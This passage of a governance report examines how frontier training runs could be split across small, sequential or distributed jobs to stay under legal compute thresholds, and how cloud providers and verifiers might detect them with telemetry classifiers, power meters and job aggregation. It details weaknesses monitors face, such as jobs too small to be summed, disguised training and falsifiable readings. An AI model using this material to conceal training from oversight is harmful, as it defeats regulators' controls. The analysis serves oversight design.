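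This comparison also suggests that parallel training jobs may be an exception to Heim and colleagues' expectation that training has little outside traffic. A provider that treated steady traffic as a sign of inference might misclassify such a job, even though it sends far more data than a typical text service.

The timing of the traffic between jobs could be a better clue than its volume. With the original DiLoCo, a job on a 10-gigabit link would spend about 11 minutes sending its update after every 50 minutes of training, and the other jobs would send theirs at the same time. But Streaming DiLoCo spreads the exchange over the whole period, so the traffic is fairly even.

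In the Covenant-72B run, each participant's update was about 2 gigabytes, judging from the compression method that Lidin and colleagues describe. In a full round, a participant sent one update and downloaded up to 19 others, or about 37 gigabytes. Over a 21-minute round, that averages about 12 megabits per second uploaded and 240 downloaded. The participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so a provider looking for direct connections between them would have found none.

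(The published timings don't quite fit these amounts. Lidin and colleagues report an average exchange time of 70 seconds, with each participant limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, the upload would take over two minutes and the downloads about ten. Either the limits applied differently from how the paper describes them, or the chips spent much less than the reported 94.5% of their time training.)

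A provider's traffic meters would register the remaining traffic at 2 gigabits per second, and probably at 12 megabits per second, but volume alone doesn't distinguish it from backups, video or file transfers. To identify it, the provider would need to know more, such as whether other jobs exchange matching amounts of data at the same times.

### Work that needs little or no exchange

Developers can split some of the computing behind a model into separate jobs without any of these methods. Seferis and Fist mention mixture-of-experts models, in which each "expert" is a part of the model that handles some of the tokens. Developers can train the experts independently and then combine them with a final round of fine-tuning. Each job only has to communicate at the end, when it delivers its finished parameters. Seferis and Fist knew of no evidence on whether this would work at frontier scale.

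Harned describes a way to combine models without training them together. Researchers had six open models read and improve on one another's answers, and the combination outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat responses. None of the six had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Harned says it is unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a combination, since there is no single new model whose training operations a regulator could count.

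Reinforcement learning is suited to separate jobs. Many machines can generate answers while a smaller group of chips uses the scored answers to update the model. The generating machines need a new copy of the model from time to time, but can work with one a few updates old. They send back mostly text, which takes up far less space than the model.

Prime Intellect used this arrangement for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part and that generating answers took four times as much computing as training. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster, so even a company that specialises in decentralised reinforcement learning has not always used it.

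Machines generating synthetic data can need even less contact, since they may use the same model throughout and deliver the text whenever it is ready. Prime Intellect organised one such project, SYNTHETIC-2, across separate machines. A provider would see each job as inference on a modest number of chips, and would be correct to classify it as inference.

How much of this work counts as training compute depends on the law. The EU guidelines include the generation of private synthetic data, while the laws in California and New York don't specify. Including it can push a model over a threshold. In the earlier invented example, a developer used 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4.8 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. If generating answers took four times as much computing as the updates, as in INTELLECT-2, it would account for 3.8 × 10²⁵ of the reinforcement learning compute. The model's total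 would be above 10²⁶ with that generation included and about 7.2 × 10²⁵ without it.

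## Recognising training when the job is small

If a developer splits a run into enough pieces, neither the number of chips nor the length of any one job looks unusual. A monitor can still try to identify the kind of work each job is doing. Training makes chips behave differently from inference or scientific computing, and some of the difference is visible on a single chip. If a provider could reliably recognise training from a single chip, a job on eight chips would be as easy to identify as one on 8,000. Earlier classifiers learned mostly from jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. Three studies from 2026 also tested disguised jobs, using readings from inside the chip, from its power cable and from the power supply of a whole data centre.

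### What training does to the hardware

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The optimiser update then applies the changes. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation and energy for the same number of tokens.

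A monitor can't use this ratio directly, because it doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed. A chip used to answer questions can do as much arithmetic as one used for training if it handles three times as much text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, compares the amount of arithmetic with the amount of data moving to and from memory in 286 setups on an H100 that involved no training. In 101 of them, the ratio of the two fell within the range for training.

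Patterns in power draw over time are more distinctive. At every training step, the chip briefly draws less power during the optimiser update, because memory speed limits the update and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. When many chips train together, they also pause to exchange gradients. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a paper on power grids, describes chips that run near full power while computing and drop to near idle during the exchange. In measurements from production jobs on H100s, the swings repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds.

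The pause for the exchange occurs only when a job uses several chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single busy A100 drew about 370 watts, and that this varied by only a few watts with the rhythm of the steps. A slow meter on the building's supply therefore suits large synchronised runs, while a small job needs readings from the chip itself.

### Training on one to eight chips

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that recent NVIDIA chips already provide. Once a second, they recorded nine values, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and how busy the chip was. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They tested a classifier on 30-second stretches of runs that were not in its training data.

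The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples and then tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised work was still above 99%, so a provider might not have to retrain the classifier for each new chip.

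A false-positive rate of 3% is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 stretches of 30 seconds, so a chip that never trained anything would produce nearly 90 false flags a day. Waiting for many flags in a row before acting would let a provider remove errors that occur at random, but not those from work that consistently resembles training.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current about 10 million times a second. The chip ran inference and three versions of training for each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work, producing 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update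 was the clearest mark of training. Accuracy stayed above 92% at every lower sampling rate they tried, down to one reading in 256, so a slower instrument may be good enough.

The inference in these recordings was narrow in scope, since the models only read prompts and never generated answers. Later evidence suggests that a classifier's accuracy depends on such details. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from the same type of chip and probe. The version trained on examples of disguised training labelled all of the prompt-reading inference as training. The version trained without those examples made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one hidden training run. The two studies differed in sampling rate, signal filtering and the models they ran. A provider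 would therefore need to test a classifier on its own machines and customers' work before relying on a published accuracy.

### Training in a facility's power supply

A treaty verifier may not have access to individual chips, but might be allowed to meter the building's power supply. Kimpson and colleagues tested this case in simulation, starting from the model of training power in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, a run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, spends 55–80% of each step computing, and draws about 30% less power while the chips exchange data.

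Real runs don't keep perfect time, because a hot or faulty chip can slow all the others for minutes or hours. A test that looks for one fixed rhythm found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% once the rhythm wandered moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a tracking method from sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each rhythm stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

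score = (1/number of frames) × (sum of contrasts along the path − sum of changes in frequency)

The first term of the score, the contrast, is the logarithm of the ratio between a rhythm's power and the typical power in its frame. The second term penalises sudden jumps in the rhythm's frequency, subtracting one point for each change of 0.0625 cycles per second. A real training run keeps a high score as its rhythm drifts, while inference produces no rhythm that lasts from frame to frame.

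When set to raise a false alarm in 1% of windows without a large run, the tracker detected 96% to 100% of undisguised runs, depending on how much their rhythm varied. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A 1% rate still means about three false alarms a day, so for longer periods Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive windows. This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

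These figures are predictions, because the test used no measured data from a real facility. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference model and did not check it against real services. The tracker searches only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds a step, or 0.17 cycles a second, which is below that range. The tracker might still pick up faster overtones of the rhythm, and a verifier could use longer frames to search for slower rhythms, but the simulation didn't cover an ordinary run with steps this long.

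Other computing work can also produce a training-like rhythm in power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. Operators may also smooth out the power swings of real training to protect the grid, which would make it harder to detect with an outside meter.

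### What disguise costs

Each study also tested training that the researchers had altered to look like something else.

| Study | Most disguised training | Hardest cases | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | At least 90% detected in 15 of 20 groups | 43–87% detected | No figure given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% detected in three of four groups | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra check for the optimiser update | 28–69% of training speed |
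| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% detected in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day | 93–267% more compute |

The first two rows show results for disguises missing from the classifier's examples. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected nearly all disguised training once its examples included the same kind of disguise, so a monitor can learn to detect known ones. But the hardest cases show that a new disguise may work for a while, and a more determined developer might find better ones than the researchers did.

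Disguising training slows it down, which partly restores the older signals. A developer that loses 28–69% of its training speed needs about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same result. If disguised, the earlier run of forty jobs on 2,500 H100s each would need between 56 and 130 such jobs to finish in the same time. These chip-hours appear on the provider's invoices whatever the chips are doing.

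The estimate is rough because Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss while training fairly small models on one chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra compute with a model of only 30 million parameters. Nobody has published such measurements for a disguised frontier run.

### Who controls the readings

How much a monitor can trust the chips' readings depends on what the suspect controls. If a customer controls only its own programs, the provider can read the values itself. If the suspect operates the hardware, it also controls the software that reports the values. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving a classifier does not help if the operator can falsify its input. A customer who rents bare machines is closer to the second case because it installs all the software.

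Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that an untrusted operator's chips would need. The chip must read out the values in a way the operator can't alter. It must sign them so that nobody can swap them on the way to the monitor, and it must prove that the monitoring software is genuine. Today's chips don't offer this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, manufacturers designed the existing counters to find software faults, not to resist tampering. The paper cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

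*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether a monitor could time small computations on the chip instead of relying on trusted counters. Other work on the chip competes with these computations for resources and changes how long they take, so the timings give some indication of how heavily the chip is in use.

An outside probe avoids the problem because the verifier owns it. But somebody has to install one near each monitored chip and protect it from interference, which is a large task in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A fast probe may also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp mention other research in which physical signals were enough to reconstruct a model's architecture and even its parameters, so developers would have good reason to object. A meter for the whole building is easier to install and reveals less, but it measures all the jobs together.

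### How the methods deal with a split run

Sequential splitting should make no difference to a classifier that looks at single chips, because the chips do the same work after a restart as before it and the classifier needs only a few seconds of readings. Parallel splitting shouldn't hide the training either. Jobs that exchange updates only every few hundred steps still run forward passes, backward passes and optimiser updates in between, and the chips within each job still communicate constantly.

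The experiments, however, were much smaller than the jobs in question. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight, all in the same server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. A piece of a frontier run might use 2,500 chips in more than 300 servers, with the model spread across many of them. Rahman and Tajdari expect such jobs to be easier to recognise, because they detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips, partly from the traffic between the chips. This is plausible, but they did not test traffic between servers, which uses different links from traffic within one.

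Even a perfect classifier would leave out some of the compute used to develop a model, because reinforcement learning involves generating answers, which the classifier would correctly label as inference. A monitor that counted only training jobs could therefore place a model below a compute threshold even though the model's total compute exceeds it.

The facility meter is less suited to detecting split runs. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, one large run uses 90% of the peak power for AI work, four smaller training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The comparison case replaces only the large run with inference. The smaller training runs are therefore part of the normal background in both cases, and the alarm threshold allows for them. Each uses 1.25% of the peak power, which would correspond to about 1,250 chips on a site with 100,000 similar chips.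 A piece of a split run that size would be part of the background that the tracker is designed not to flag.

The tracker still raised the alarm when the largest run used only a fifth of the power. But the simulation gave the freed power to the smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and their stronger rhythms may have helped trigger the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues did not test a facility where one run was split into dozens of equal jobs.

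If forty equal jobs run out of step, their combined swing in power draw is only about √40, or 6.3, times that of one job, whereas a single run on all the chips would swing forty times as much. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes this partial cancellation as a standard assumption in power supply planning, and examines whether a shared power limit could bring the jobs into step. The tracker compares each rhythm with the rest of the signal, so it might still recognise forty jobs with nearly the same step time. Jobs with different step times would be harder to recognise because their rhythms would blur together. Forty jobs at forty sites would be harder still, unless each made up much of its site's load.

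*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that if a single job spans several campuses and exchanges gradients after every step, the power at each campus follows the same rhythm. A verifier with a meter at each site could look for this shared rhythm. Jobs that train separately for hundreds of steps don't have to be synchronised, so their power rhythms would match less closely or not at all.

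Even when the rhythm of training can be detected in power readings, the readings don't show how large the run is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation could be hidden.

### Many unrelated jobs look the same

Small training jobs are common and lawful. Companies fine-tune open models on their own documents, universities run experiments and developers try out ideas before a large run. A monitor that recognises a small job as training therefore has little reason to suspect it.

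Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 small jobs are training, and forty of those are pieces of one frontier run. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 3,960 training jobs and wrongly flag about 180 others. The forty pieces would make up about 1% of the flagged jobs, and would still make up 1% if the classifier were perfect. Better accuracy hardly helps to find the frontier run, because nearly all the other flagged jobs are also training.

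The classifiers can't narrow the list much further, partly because they don't rely on absolute levels, which is also why they work on small jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp chose measurements that don't depend on the absolute strength of the current. Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage version ignores absolute levels of power and memory use when it separates training from inference, so that it doesn't depend on particular chips and models. The classifiers' results therefore apply to jobs of many sizes but give very little information about the size of the run behind those jobs.

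Similar readings don't show that jobs belong together either. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* describes data centres that are increasingly filled with nearly identical jobs, including many fine-tuning jobs. If two companies fine-tune the same open model on the same type of chip, the readings from their jobs may be as similar as those from two parts of one run.

Requiring customers to declare their work wouldn't solve this. Kimpson tested a check that learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200 with a model of 168 million parameters, it flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches with undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It needed recordings from several days to work well. In a rough test with recordings from a single day, it misclassified 29% of the same kind of inference on other days as undeclared. An alarm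 shows only that the work differs from the declaration, so a customer who declares a small training job and then runs it would pass the check, even if the job was one of forty pieces of a large run.

Recognising training also doesn't show what it produced. Kimpson's check also flagged every stretch of a run that performed every step of training but discarded each update, so it never improved a model. To connect two jobs, a monitor would have to know whether one started from the other's checkpoint or whether they exchanged updates, and it can't determine either from a chip's power draw or temperature.

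## Adding separate jobs back together

A classifier that recognises training on a single chip can't identify which jobs belong to the same run. Seferis and Fist propose adding up the jobs. The provider labels each job by its size, speed and network links, sums each customer's labelled jobs, and refers large totals to an inspector, all without reading the customer's code or data. In theory, this works fairly well against a run split into a few large jobs. It is much weaker against many small jobs, because the provider discards them before calculating the total.

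### Five assumptions

Seferis and Fist assume the following about providers and developers:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies have the hardware to train frontier models.
2. These companies can record what hardware each job requests and for how long, how much data moves between its nodes and in and out of the cluster, how much energy it uses and, where necessary, how busy its chips are.
3. They check their customers' identities, so they know who runs which job.
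4. They report large jobs and the customers behind them to one another or to a central body, using identifiers in place of names.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months, so a scheme that forces the work to take three years or more has succeeded.

The assumption about records has the best support. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six commercial providers indicated that companies like theirs often already collect such readings to improve their services. The assumption about shared reports has the least support. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it only partly holds today, and they expect the main obstacle to be political, because countries would have to agree on a common body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out privately owned data centres.

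Heim and colleagues argue that the small number of providers limits how far a developer can split a run to stay below the legal threshold. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its total at each one below the threshold. Finding that many with enough chips would be hard. But a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only four providers to stay below 10²⁶ at each. The argument also assumes that every provider adds up all of a customer's jobs, because otherwise a developer could split the whole run into small jobs at a single provider that doesn't.

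### Labelling jobs and adding them up

The provider starts by asking the customer what the job is for. If the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training". If not, the provider compares the job with three limits:

- The limit on total compute is far below the legal threshold, because several jobs may add up to one run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations where the legal threshold is 10²⁶.
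- The limit on throughput is low enough that a frontier run below it would take three to four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP and three years, this is the earlier figure of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- The limit on bandwidth between nodes corresponds to the speed of the best links between AI chips.

A job gets the label "training" if it reaches all three limits, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none. The provider calculates total compute and throughput from the rented hardware, so a customer can't lower them by leaving chips idle.

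The provider then searches all of one customer's jobs, except the "non-training" ones, for groups that might form a single run. It adds up jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of both. If any group's total reaches the legal threshold or its throughput reaches the limit, the provider refers the customer for inspection.

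The pseudocode needs repair before anyone could use it. Its input is a list of jobs that are running or waiting to run, so a developer who submitted each job only after the last had ended would never have two on the list. The accompanying explanation refers to all of a customer's jobs, which presumably includes finished ones, and the provider would have to keep records of those for years. The pseudocode also collects only jobs labelled "potentially training" and leaves out those labelled "training", which is almost certainly an oversight. It also checks every subset of jobs, and forty jobs have over a trillion subsets. This problem is easier to fix. Adding a job never lowers the total, so the provider only has to find the largest permissible set.

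### A customer with six jobs

Suppose a customer runs six jobs on H100s at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak. The provider sets the bandwidth limit at 400 gigabits per second for each chip, which is the speed of the links on the SAKURAONE cluster. It sets the limit on data exchange at 100 terabytes.

| Job | Chips | Days | Fast links | Total FLOP | FLOP per second | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
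| 1. Pre-training | 30,000 | 1–40 | Yes | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Training |
| 2. Pre-training, resumed | 30,000 | 41–80 | Yes | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | Training |
| 3. Second copy of the model | 15,000 | 41–80 | Yes | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ | Training |
| 4. Inference service | 5,000 | 1–80 | No | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | Potentially training |
| 5. Simulation | 16 | 81 | Yes | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | Potentially training |
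| 6. Fine-tuning | 8 | 1–80 | No | 2.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | Non-training |

The provider knows only the jobs' figures, not their purpose. Job 2 follows Job 1, so the provider adds them and gets 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Jobs 2 and 3 run at the same time and exchange 200 terabytes, so it adds them too and gets 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither sum reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but all three jobs total 1.03 × 10²⁶, so the provider refers the customer for inspection.

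The provider leaves the inference service out of this sum because the service overlaps with the training jobs and exchanges no data with them. If the service had shut down on day 40, the provider would have added it to job 2, since the provider combines jobs that follow one another without requiring any other sign of a connection. The provider includes the simulation because it has fast links and comes after the training, though it adds almost nothing to the sum. The provider drops the fine-tuning job because it reaches none of the limits, even though it is real training and performs forty times as many operations as the simulation.

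Once the pseudocode is fixed to include jobs labelled "training", the provider doesn't need these sums, because exceeding the throughput limit is enough for a referral. Job 1 alone runs at about eleven times that limit, so the provider would refer the customer on the first day. It would also refer a company that ran only the inference service, whose throughput is nearly twice the limit.

### Can disguise only add computation?

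Seferis and Fist defend the labels by arguing that a developer can disguise training only by adding fake activity, which can't reduce the total compute, throughput and bandwidth that the training needs. They are right about the total, which rises if the disguise slows the training down.

A developer can halve throughput and still perform the same number of operations by using half the chips for twice as long. The claim that throughput will stay high therefore depends on the assumption that developers have deadlines and won't wait three years. Bandwidth can also fall if the developer uses training methods that exchange updates less often.

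A large disguised training job would still enter the sum, because the labels depend on how many chips a customer rents, for how long and with what links, and a disguise changes none of these. The disguise would make it harder to decide later which of the flagged customers were really training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* therefore seems to go too far in saying that the defence against structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise training so well that the provider fails to recognise it.

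### Jobs in a row depend on the rate limit

Seferis and Fist claim that splitting a run into successive jobs makes no difference, because the provider monitors throughput. A little algebra shows how much of the work the throughput limit does. If successive jobs run at rates r₁, r₂ and so on for times t₁, t₂ and so on, their combined rate is:

(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + …)

The combined rate of successive jobs is an average of their individual rates, so it is never higher than the rate of the fastest job. Checking the combined rate therefore finds nothing that checking each job would miss. The same is true of checking their total compute. If successive jobs reach 10²⁶ FLOP within three years, at least one of them must have run at 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second or more, and the provider could have flagged that job when it started.

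The claim is correct, but not because of the sum. The sum is useful for clearing customers who exceed the rate limit only briefly. The pseudocode doesn't use it that way, because it refers any customer who exceeds either limit. A provider could instead refer only customers who exceed both. In the earlier example of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four jobs on 100,000 H100s, the provider would then refer the customer after 29 days instead of on the first day, with 59 days of training left. That delay seems worth accepting to avoid inspecting everyone who rents 2,700 chips for an afternoon.

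### Jobs side by side depend on visible traffic

The rates of jobs that run at the same time add up, and the sum can reveal a run that no single job would. But the provider only adds jobs that exchange enough data. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the jobs can train almost independently, for instance as separate experts that the developer combines at the end. They consider this unlikely at frontier scale. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in data exchange would leave a lot of traffic, and that exchanges at regular intervals would form a recognisable pattern.

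They suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then setting the data limit a few orders of magnitude lower. For Llama 3.1 405B, 810 gigabytes times 1.2 million updates is about 970,000 terabytes. Lowering that by three orders of magnitude gives a limit of 970 terabytes. A copy that sent 16-bit updates every 500 steps would send about 1,900 terabytes over the whole run, so it would cross the limit halfway through. With 4-bit updates, it would send about 490 terabytes and never cross the limit.

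A limit of 97 terabytes would catch both, but ordinary backups of a model this size, made every six hours, would also reach it in less than five days. Backups go to storage and not to another job, but the participants in Covenant-72B also exchanged their updates through a storage service, so the destination of the data would not always distinguish backups from updates.

The pattern has also become less reliable, because newer methods spread the exchange evenly over time. Seferis and Fist based their confidence partly on small experiments, which larger ones have since superseded.

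### Jobs too small to be added

The central difficulty with this approach is that a provider following the procedure leaves a job out of every sum if the job stays below all three limits, however many such jobs the customer has. A customer can therefore keep parts of a training run out of the sum by splitting it into smaller jobs. Lowering the limits would bring those parts back in, but would also add a great deal of innocent work.

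The job records from SAKURAONE give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days, in nodes of eight, and the provider chooses which jobs to add together by node count alone. The count of pieces ignores any efficiency lost by splitting the run.

| Jobs that enter the sum | Number of equal pieces at which the run stays out | Share of SAKURAONE's jobs that enter | Share of its chip time |
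|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 nodes | 254 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| More than one node | 4,063 | 23.1% | 98.2% |
| All jobs | Cannot stay out | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the limit from 17 nodes to two covers seven times as many ordinary jobs, but it also means the run must be split into sixteen times as many pieces. By Epoch AI's rough rule for training with many copies, 4,063 copies would need about five times as much compute as a single cluster, so the run would need even more servers.

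Memory requirements also help the provider, because they currently limit how small the jobs can be when pre-training a very large model. In 16-bit form, Llama 3.1 405B needs more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. By ordinary methods, each copy therefore has to span many nodes with fast links, which makes it subject to the bandwidth limit. A smaller model fits on one server but needs far more text to reach the same total compute. A model with 120 billion parameters would need about 140 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

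Reinforcement learning has no such minimum, because each copy of the model that generates answers can run on a few chips. A provider would label each of these small jobs "non-training" and drop it, even where the law counts the work towards the model's total.

If the provider added up all the computing a customer did, it would not matter how finely the customer divided it. But a company serving a model on 16,384 H100s would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months, at an assumed 40% utilisation, without training anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises treaty verifiers to assume that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud provider's customers. A verifier who took that literally would add up all the computing in a data centre, and a data centre with 100,000 busy H100s passes 10²⁶ FLOP every month.

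A better compromise might be to add up only the work that looks like training from the chips' activity, whatever the size of the job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. That error rate is high for judging single jobs but matters less in a total. If a service performed 10²⁷ FLOP of inference and the errors were spread evenly, the provider would wrongly count 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the legal threshold. The overcount could be much larger if the errors were concentrated in one kind of inference, and the provider would still miss the answers generated for reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have tested combining a classifier with a running total in this way.

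*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method that doesn't require adding jobs together. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters, and a verifier later examines a random sample of chips. Spreading a run over more chips for less time each weakens the method of adding up jobs, but the paper proves that it doesn't reduce the chance of detection by sampling. Halving the time doubles the number of chips that took part and at most halves each chip's chance of holding a snapshot. However, the verifier needs chips that save trustworthy snapshots, whereas Seferis and Fist mostly rely on records that providers already keep.

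### How many ordinary jobs would be flagged

A job is flagged if it reaches any one limit, so the bandwidth limit alone would flag almost any job that uses several nodes of a modern AI cluster. Every node on SAKURAONE has fast links, so the 23.1% of jobs that used more than one node would all be "potentially training". *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares clusters in which fewer than 7% of jobs asked for more than eight chips. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) analyses 3,079 training jobs of at least 128 chips from a single company cluster. The bandwidth limit would probably flag all of them.

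Scientific users would also be affected. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that jobs that use several nodes of Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer, typically last one to three hours.

Large operators can run hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) extracts 77.83 million separate executions from about half a year of one production trace, or about 420,000 a day. If 7% of them were flagged, which is only a guess for a different kind of cluster, the provider would have 29,000 new entries every day. It could ignore machines too small for frontier training, but that might not help much. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that only 30.8% of the machines in Alibaba's fleet can host a job that needs eight chips, but those machines hold 74.3% of the chips.

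These numbers are manageable if a label only adds a job to the sum. Software can easily add up 29,000 jobs, and short ones hardly affect the total, since it would take about 180,000 jobs like the one-day simulation in the example to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The numbers become a problem if the label itself leads to an inspection, which Seferis and Fist also suggest. They accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but the bandwidth limit does not depend on what a company can afford.

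### An argument, not a trial

Seferis and Fist support their method with reasoning and pseudocode. They did not run it on a provider's records, they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and they leave most of the limits for others to set. Their paper, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, shows that certain kinds of splitting can't escape the sum if the five assumptions hold and the limits are well chosen. That result is mostly arithmetic and doesn't need a trial, but the paper gives no evidence on how many innocent customers would reach an inspector, which is an empirical question.

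*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists two parts of the groundwork for adding jobs back together as unsolved: classifying workloads and verifying compute workloads.

A proper trial would need records of jobs whose correct grouping is already known, including runs that a test team had split on purpose. Public traces are a poor substitute. Seferis and Fist say that the available datasets don't represent frontier training. Even routine records can be incomplete. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* could match only 47.1% of the executions in its trace to the trace's records of scheduling delays.

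### Signs that two jobs belong together

The procedure adds successive jobs together based only on their order in time. A provider that wanted fewer false alarms could require stronger evidence that the jobs are connected, and a split run leaves some such evidence.

The most direct sign that two jobs belong to the same run is a checkpoint that one writes and the other reads. A checkpoint's size depends on the model, so a provider could look for transfers of the same size. But every restart after a hardware fault produces the same match, and unrelated teams that start from the same open model also load files of the same size. If the provider could confirm that the files were identical, it could rule out many coincidences, though two companies might still have downloaded the same model.

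Regular data exchange between jobs suggests that they are training one model in parallel. Heim and colleagues regard traffic between nodes as a sign that the nodes are working on the same task, even when the provider can't tell what the task is. They think a single provider can fairly easily recognise a run spread over its own data centres, because it sees all of them. But regularity alone is weak evidence. The designers of SAKURAONE planned for two or three 256-chip jobs to run at once, each saving several terabytes every hour. Those jobs would send similar amounts of data at similar intervals without contacting one another, so the provider would have to check whether one job reads what another has written.

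Jobs in a split run may also use the same storage, but so may nearly all of a customer's other work. Konishi and colleagues describe a single two-petabyte file system that served all the jobs on their cluster, from training to data generation. Shared storage is more informative if the jobs belong to customers who claim to be unconnected.

Timing is the easiest sign to observe and probably the weakest. In a split run, the jobs may be equally long, and each may start as soon as the last one ends. Ordinary scheduling produces the same pattern. SAKURAONE's scheduler lets users make one job wait for another, for example to evaluate a model after training it. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), the run times of 7,399 jobs bunch at particular values, which suggests that many users choose the same preset time limits. The study also found that jobs on several chips or nodes wait longer in the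 queue, and suggests that this may push frustrated users towards one-chip jobs. People may therefore split up their work just to start it sooner.

An inspector can't treat these signs as independent and multiply the odds, because a single honest team that trains a model, saves it every hour to a shared file system and resumes after each failure will produce nearly all of them. The signs are good evidence that jobs are related, but an inspector can learn little from them about why the developer split the jobs.

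## Linking jobs to one customer across accounts and providers

To add up a customer's jobs, a provider has to know which jobs belong to that customer. If a developer rents chips in the names of four companies, the provider keeps four totals, each of which may be too small to stand out. Checkpoints and network traffic can suggest that jobs are related, but a provider sees them only on its own machines. The provider can also ask who controls each account, as banks have long had to do.

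### How banks deal with split payments

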